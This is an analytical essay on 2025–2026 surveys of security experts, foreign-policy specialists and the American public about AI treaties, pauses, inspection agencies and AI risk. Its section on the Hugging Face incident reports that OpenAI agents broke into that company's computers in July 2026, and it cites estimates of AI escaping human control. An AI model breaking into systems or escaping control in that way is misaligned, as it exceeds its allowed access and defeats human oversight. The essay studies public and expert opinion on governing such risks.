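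### More risk than they would accept?

In the survey's most quoted finding, 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. (Coincidentally, 61% also supported arms control.) The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents chose a range for its probability, such as 1% to under 5%, and the highest risk that society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

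Only 56 of the 111 participants gave a definite answer to both questions. The percentages imply that about 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than they would accept, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 34 in the first two groups are a majority only because the ties are included, and someone in a tie could expect a 2% risk and accept 4%, or the reverse. According to a heading in the report's appendix, most experts place the risk above their threshold, but only 45% of the 56 did. The 34 are also just 31% of all participants, although many of the rest declined to give a number and might have been just as worried.

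We also can't conclude that the 34 want a pause. Only 12% of the sample, about 13 people, would "strongly prioritize safety" over speed, so at least about 20 of the 34 would not. Similarly, more AI researchers worry about AI than want to slow it down. Some security officials may fear losing the lead to China, while others may think better testing would reduce the risk to a level they could accept.

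### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organisation and think tank, opened its survey on the same day and closed it on 16 June. It emailed its own members and those of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete.

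Respondents rated how coherent they expected international AI governance to be by 2035. A score of 100 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and the lowest score meant that each would run its own competing system. The median score was 29, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50.

The score of 29 is strong evidence that these experts don't expect one set of rules for the world, but weaker evidence about a deal between the two leading AI powers. An expert might choose 29 because they expect Washington and Beijing to agree on inspections while other countries set their own rules, so the score shouldn't be read as a 29% chance of a global agreement.

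The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also has a question about something very close to an international monitoring body. Respondents estimate how likely it is that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will impose binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI, with verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting", like the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This too is a forecast, so experts who want such a treaty and experts who oppose it could both answer "very unlikely". The questionnaire does not ask whether respondents want one. In the closest question, they rank four possible futures by how stable each would make the world.

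The next question asks what would most likely have driven a binding framework if one had emerged by 2035. The most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, ahead of the European Union, the United Nations and others. Because the question assumes that a framework emerged, experts could choose this answer and still think such an agreement unlikely. For example, someone who saw a 10% chance of a binding framework, and a 50% chance that any such framework would come from a US-China deal, would put the chance of a framework emerging that way at 5%. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls the deal "a dim prospect", but that is their own judgement of US-China relations.

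More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. They rated several events one at a time, so the summary is wrong to say that more than 70% consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. About as many said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which would seem to be true almost by definition. Those who didn't may have expected countries to sign the treaty and ignore it.

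Respondents were even more pessimistic about domestic institutions such as regulators and courts. Only 5%, or about 12 people, expected them to have kept pace with AI by 2035. That is also a problem for international agreements, because national agencies would have to carry out most of them.

### Who answered, and who paid

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important policy issue, since those people are more likely to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. They say they wanted experienced people rather than a representative sample. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach. This is a fair defence of the survey as a record of what some well-placed officials think. A weaker defence, in the foreword, is that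 the sample size was designed to keep the group from being too biased in either direction. Inviting more people from the same networks would not remove a bias in those networks.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, sponsored the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), quotes the sponsor's head of AI and national security calling the results a "wake up call for policymakers". *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event he urged American officials to talk to China in detail about AI. According to the report, however, its authors alone are responsible for its analysis, and supporters do not determine its conclusions.

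The results give some support to this, since a sponsor who could dictate the findings would hardly have wanted international coordination to rank last, or safety and speed to come out nearly level. The publicity is less accurate than the report. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the report 33% is the median estimate of the probability, so half the respondents put the chance at 33% or lower. The lead author told the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, which a median of 33% doesn't support.

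CFR's survey had a different funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Brandt and Segal also say they sought expert expectations, not a statistically representative sample. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3%, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, although Brandt and Segal describe the respondents as voices from around the world. The survey therefore can't show what Chinese or European specialists expect. About 41% of respondents were 65 or older.

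### Other specialists, in America and abroad

Other surveys of specialists have so far added little on AI agreements. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed strategists from many countries in late 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036*, but it recruited them from its own network and asked them mainly for forecasts. A regular poll that tries to contact every international-relations scholar in the United States is a better model for recruitment, but its March 2026 edition, described in *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), was about the Iran war.

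The Council of Councils, from which CFR drew part of its sample, has asked separately what world leaders should prioritize and where progress is most likely. In 2017 the heads of its think tanks named violent conflict between states as the top priority, but thought that fighting terrorism had the most potential for progress, according to the Genron NPO's *Report Card on International Cooperation 2016-2017* (2017). Asking both questions about AI would show whether specialists who are pessimistic about the prospects for a treaty still support one.

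Specialists who write about AI agreements often support more than they expect governments to agree to. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the pace of frontier AI. That month the Atlantic Council published an article whose title begins *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* and ends by telling readers not to count them out either. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts in a joint dialogue made a more modest proposal, that both governments prepare for a crisis in which an AI system interferes with nuclear command or launches a cyber operation. Their dialogue is some evidence that Chinese specialists want safeguards too, though a joint statement can't show how many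 do.

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for an AI treaty, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. It sees more potential in agreements on AI in nuclear systems, which is also the area where the national-security professionals agreed most.

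Despite that history, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus in 2025 still gave a 30% chance that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2035 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*). Even a treaty without inspectors would count. Expectations may have risen since, because AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Both of the year's big specialist surveys closed before that visit and before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

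## Does support hold over time and after people hear both sides?

In the two surveys that had Americans read the case against AI treaties, large majorities still favoured them. It is harder to tell whether support for a pause or an inspection agency has grown, because no pollster appears to have published the same question about either twice since 2023. General worry about AI has barely changed since then, though it has risen among young people. Voters in a September 2026 poll ranked AI last among 13 issues.

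### Voting after a briefing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to put respondents in a legislator's position. They read a briefing, judge arguments for and against a proposal, rate how acceptable it is from 0 to 10, and then vote on it. Experts from each side of the debate check the text beforehand.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the full questionnaire for the latest edition, which 1,202 adults from opt-in panels answered between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal was a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Under the treaty, AI could still find a target, but a human would have to decide whether to attack it. Member countries would let a UN agency inspect their weapons systems.

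Respondents read four arguments in this order:

| Argument | Found it convincing | Found it very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons without human control are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians | 81% | 48% |
| Against: AI weapons are more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries that cheat or don't sign would gain an advantage | 60% | 22% |
| Against: existing treaties already ban weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately | 64% | 24% |
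| For: nobody will know how well these weapons work until they are used in war, and an enemy might hack them | 74% | 34% |

In the final vote, 74% favoured working towards the treaty and 26% opposed it. Support was 75% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

At least 34% of respondents must have found the first opposing argument convincing and still favoured the treaty (60 + 74 − 100). That is encouraging for supporters of AI agreements, because the argument raises the problem of cheating. But it also mentions accuracy and soldiers' safety, so we can't tell how many people found the point about cheating convincing.

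The 74% is probably somewhat too high, because respondents could not answer "not sure" and the supporters' case came first and last. On the acceptability scale, 66% gave the treaty more than 5, the score for "just tolerable". At least 8% of respondents therefore voted for a treaty they found no better than tolerable.

The survey also can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because respondents weren't asked for their opinions before the briefing. Ordinary polls offer a rough comparison on domestic regulation. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* cites an April 2025 poll in which 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. Among those who took a side, 77% agreed (58 / 75). After the Maryland briefing, 79% favoured government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people's lives. The proposals differ, but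 the similar results give no sign that hearing both sides greatly raises or lowers support for regulation.

### From weapons to AI laboratories

An earlier edition of the study, *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024), asked about a proposal much closer to an international monitoring body. It surveyed 3,610 registered voters, also from an opt-in source, from 16 to 23 February 2024. The proposal was a treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that humans could always shut these programs down, that the programs were secure against hacking and misuse, and that they caused no major unintended problems. An international agency would inspect countries' AI projects and help fix any problems.

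After reading an argument on each side, 77% of respondents wanted the United States to work with other countries to create such a treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. Majorities in both parties found the opposing argument convincing, but many more people found the supporting one convincing.

This is the best evidence that Americans would accept international inspection of AI laboratories. The briefing was reasonably balanced. Respondents read that more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that some experts considered fears of uncontrollable AI unrealistic and unsupported by evidence. But respondents had already spent much of the survey reading about harm from AI, which may have made them more receptive to a treaty.

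The proposal did not include a halt, so the 77% does not measure support for a verified pause. It also did not name China, so respondents could have imagined China inside the treaty, with inspectors in its data centres, or outside it and under pressure to join. Wanting the government to work towards a treaty is also a smaller commitment than accepting whatever it negotiates.

The 2025 survey did not repeat the question about laboratories. Its weapons treaty would have UN officials inspect American weapons, but it may be a weak test of attitudes to inspection because many respondents may have hardly thought about being inspected. Neither opposing argument mentioned military secrets or foreign inspectors, and the final question mentioned only the ban, although the summary just above it included the inspections. Fathom's survey suggests that support would be lower if the question spelled out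 the loss of American control.

The treaty also appealed to different people than a pause does. It was supported by 78% of men and 71% of women, and by 87% of people with a postgraduate degree and 69% of those who had not gone beyond high school. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, the pause ranked higher among women and people without a degree. Perhaps educated people have more confidence in treaties, which would fit RAND's findings on income and multinational partnerships. But support for government testing followed the same pattern in the Maryland survey, so the cause may be the survey's format. If people who struggle with long texts answer more or less at random, their results will be closer to 50%.

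### Other tests of information

The experiments described earlier gave people much less information than the Maryland surveys did. In YouGov's 2023 test on a pause, a sentence from critics made almost no difference. But in the May 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, one-sided questions about China lowered support for limits on AI by 16 points.

Support for restrictions therefore seems to hold up fairly well when people read arguments from both sides, but less well when they hear only the argument about China. In a real campaign, people are likely to hear only one side, at least if they get their news from a single source. We don't know whether a reply, such as that inspectors would also visit Chinese laboratories, would restore the lost support.

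A deliberative poll could test this better. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together, often for a weekend, to question experts and talk to each other, and then survey them again. A comparison group takes both surveys without attending. No deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have held a vote on a verified pause or an AI inspection treaty.

### Has opinion changed?

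Support for the weapons treaty was 81% in the 2024 Maryland survey and 74% in the 2025 survey. Chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point difference between samples of this size, but the first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. The share who said they had read or heard at least some news about AI developments also fell, from 75% to 69%. Americans were unlikely to be hearing less about AI, so the second sample was probably just less interested in the news.

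The change in samples may not explain the whole decline, though. Support for five domestic proposals moved by no more than 4 points in either direction, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for the treaty fell by 8 points among Democrats but only 2 among Republicans. Americans may really have become a little less supportive of the treaty, but we would need a third survey to be confident.

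The longest series of identical questions is about feelings and not policy. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report these shares who were more concerned:

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
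| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The national figure has been flat since then because changes in different age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

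Younger and older Americans now differ by only 4 points. The gap was 32 points in the AI Policy Institute's survey from the same month, perhaps because that survey covered only likely voters. Older Americans may therefore not stand out in their worry about AI as much as that survey suggested.

Answers to another repeated question have varied more. In a Bentley University-Gallup series, the share saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). YouGov found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 40% within a few months around the start of 2025. Opinion can therefore appear stable, improving or worsening, depending on which survey and years are compared.

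Young adults' growing worry about AI may not lead to more support for a treaty. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. A monitoring body that checked whether AI was safe would do little to prevent job losses. A pause might delay them, so if young people are worried mainly about work, their worry should help the case for a pause more than the case for inspections.

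### Is AI moving too fast?

Several pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development in 2026. Because they asked different questions, the apparent trend in their results may not be real. The results appear in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), an Economist/YouGov poll reported by YouGov (2026), a survey described in Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*, and the AP-NORC poll described by Labow.

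| Poll | Date and sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February; adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May; adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | None reported |
| Gold | September; 1,502 registered voters | Half | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | 64% | About 25% | 8% | Not given |

Differences between the questions explain the table better than a real change in opinion, which would mean that alarm rose by 8 points in the spring, collapsed over the summer and recovered within weeks. YouGov's answers add up to 100% with no unsure respondents. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest thought AI was moving too fast, slightly more than in YouGov's poll. The safest conclusion is that a majority of Americans, probably around two thirds, have thought so throughout the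 year.

These questions don't measure what people want done about the pace of AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could want a treaty, a pause, a few more rules or more time to get used to it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of incident advocates of a pause had warned about. Most of the specialists in the Council on Foreign Relations' survey expected a serious AI accident to make international governance more coherent. An accident could do this by increasing public pressure, so it would be useful to know whether the break-in changed public opinion.

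The few available comparisons suggest that general attitudes toward AI didn't change much between March and September. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In its September poll, the figures were 53% and 34%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be at least 4 points, so the polls would have detected a large increase in worry but could have missed a small one.

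However, the question was about daily life. Someone could be alarmed that AI agents had attacked another company's computers and still find a chatbot as useful as before. A repeated question about losing control of AI would be a better test. Quinnipiac's September question about threats to human survival might have worked, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure to compare it with.

YouGov repeated a question about AI ending humanity after three years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some of the increase among liberals may have come after the break-in, but most of it could just as well have come before.

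Another YouGov poll, from 18 to 21 September, was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Even if that rise was recent, the break-in is only one possible cause. Others include the Anthropic researcher's resignation and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown, which were also recent news. Pew last measured concern weeks before the break-in, so we may learn more from its next poll.

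### How much do people care?

Gold reports that AI came last when a September poll asked registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about, although half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. The result is more credible because Bores had no obvious interest in finding that voters rank AI low.

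This doesn't necessarily conflict with the AP-NORC poll, where eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, because respondents didn't have to rank their priorities. Many people apparently want the government to control AI but don't mind very much if their own representative does nothing about it.

Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. A politician from either party could still win over voters by proposing a pause or a treaty, but those voters may not reward the proposal.

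Gallup found that 70% consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But in the 2025 Maryland survey, 35% said they had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI, even after a briefing that described those concerns and should have reminded them of anything they had heard.

"Not sure" answers also suggest that many opinions are loosely held. About one in six people were unsure when Pew asked about pace and when Verasight asked about a pause, and nearly one in five were unsure when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international standards. The Maryland surveys pushed unsure people to choose, so the 77% who favoured inspections probably include some of them.

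These opinions could change once politicians start arguing about a specific agreement, most likely because of party loyalty. In 2024, 71% of Republicans favoured an inspection agency, but they had not yet heard their own party's leaders attack one. Worry about AI has already become more partisan. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A partisan split matters for any formal treaty, which needs two thirds of the US Senate and so, in practice, support from both parties.
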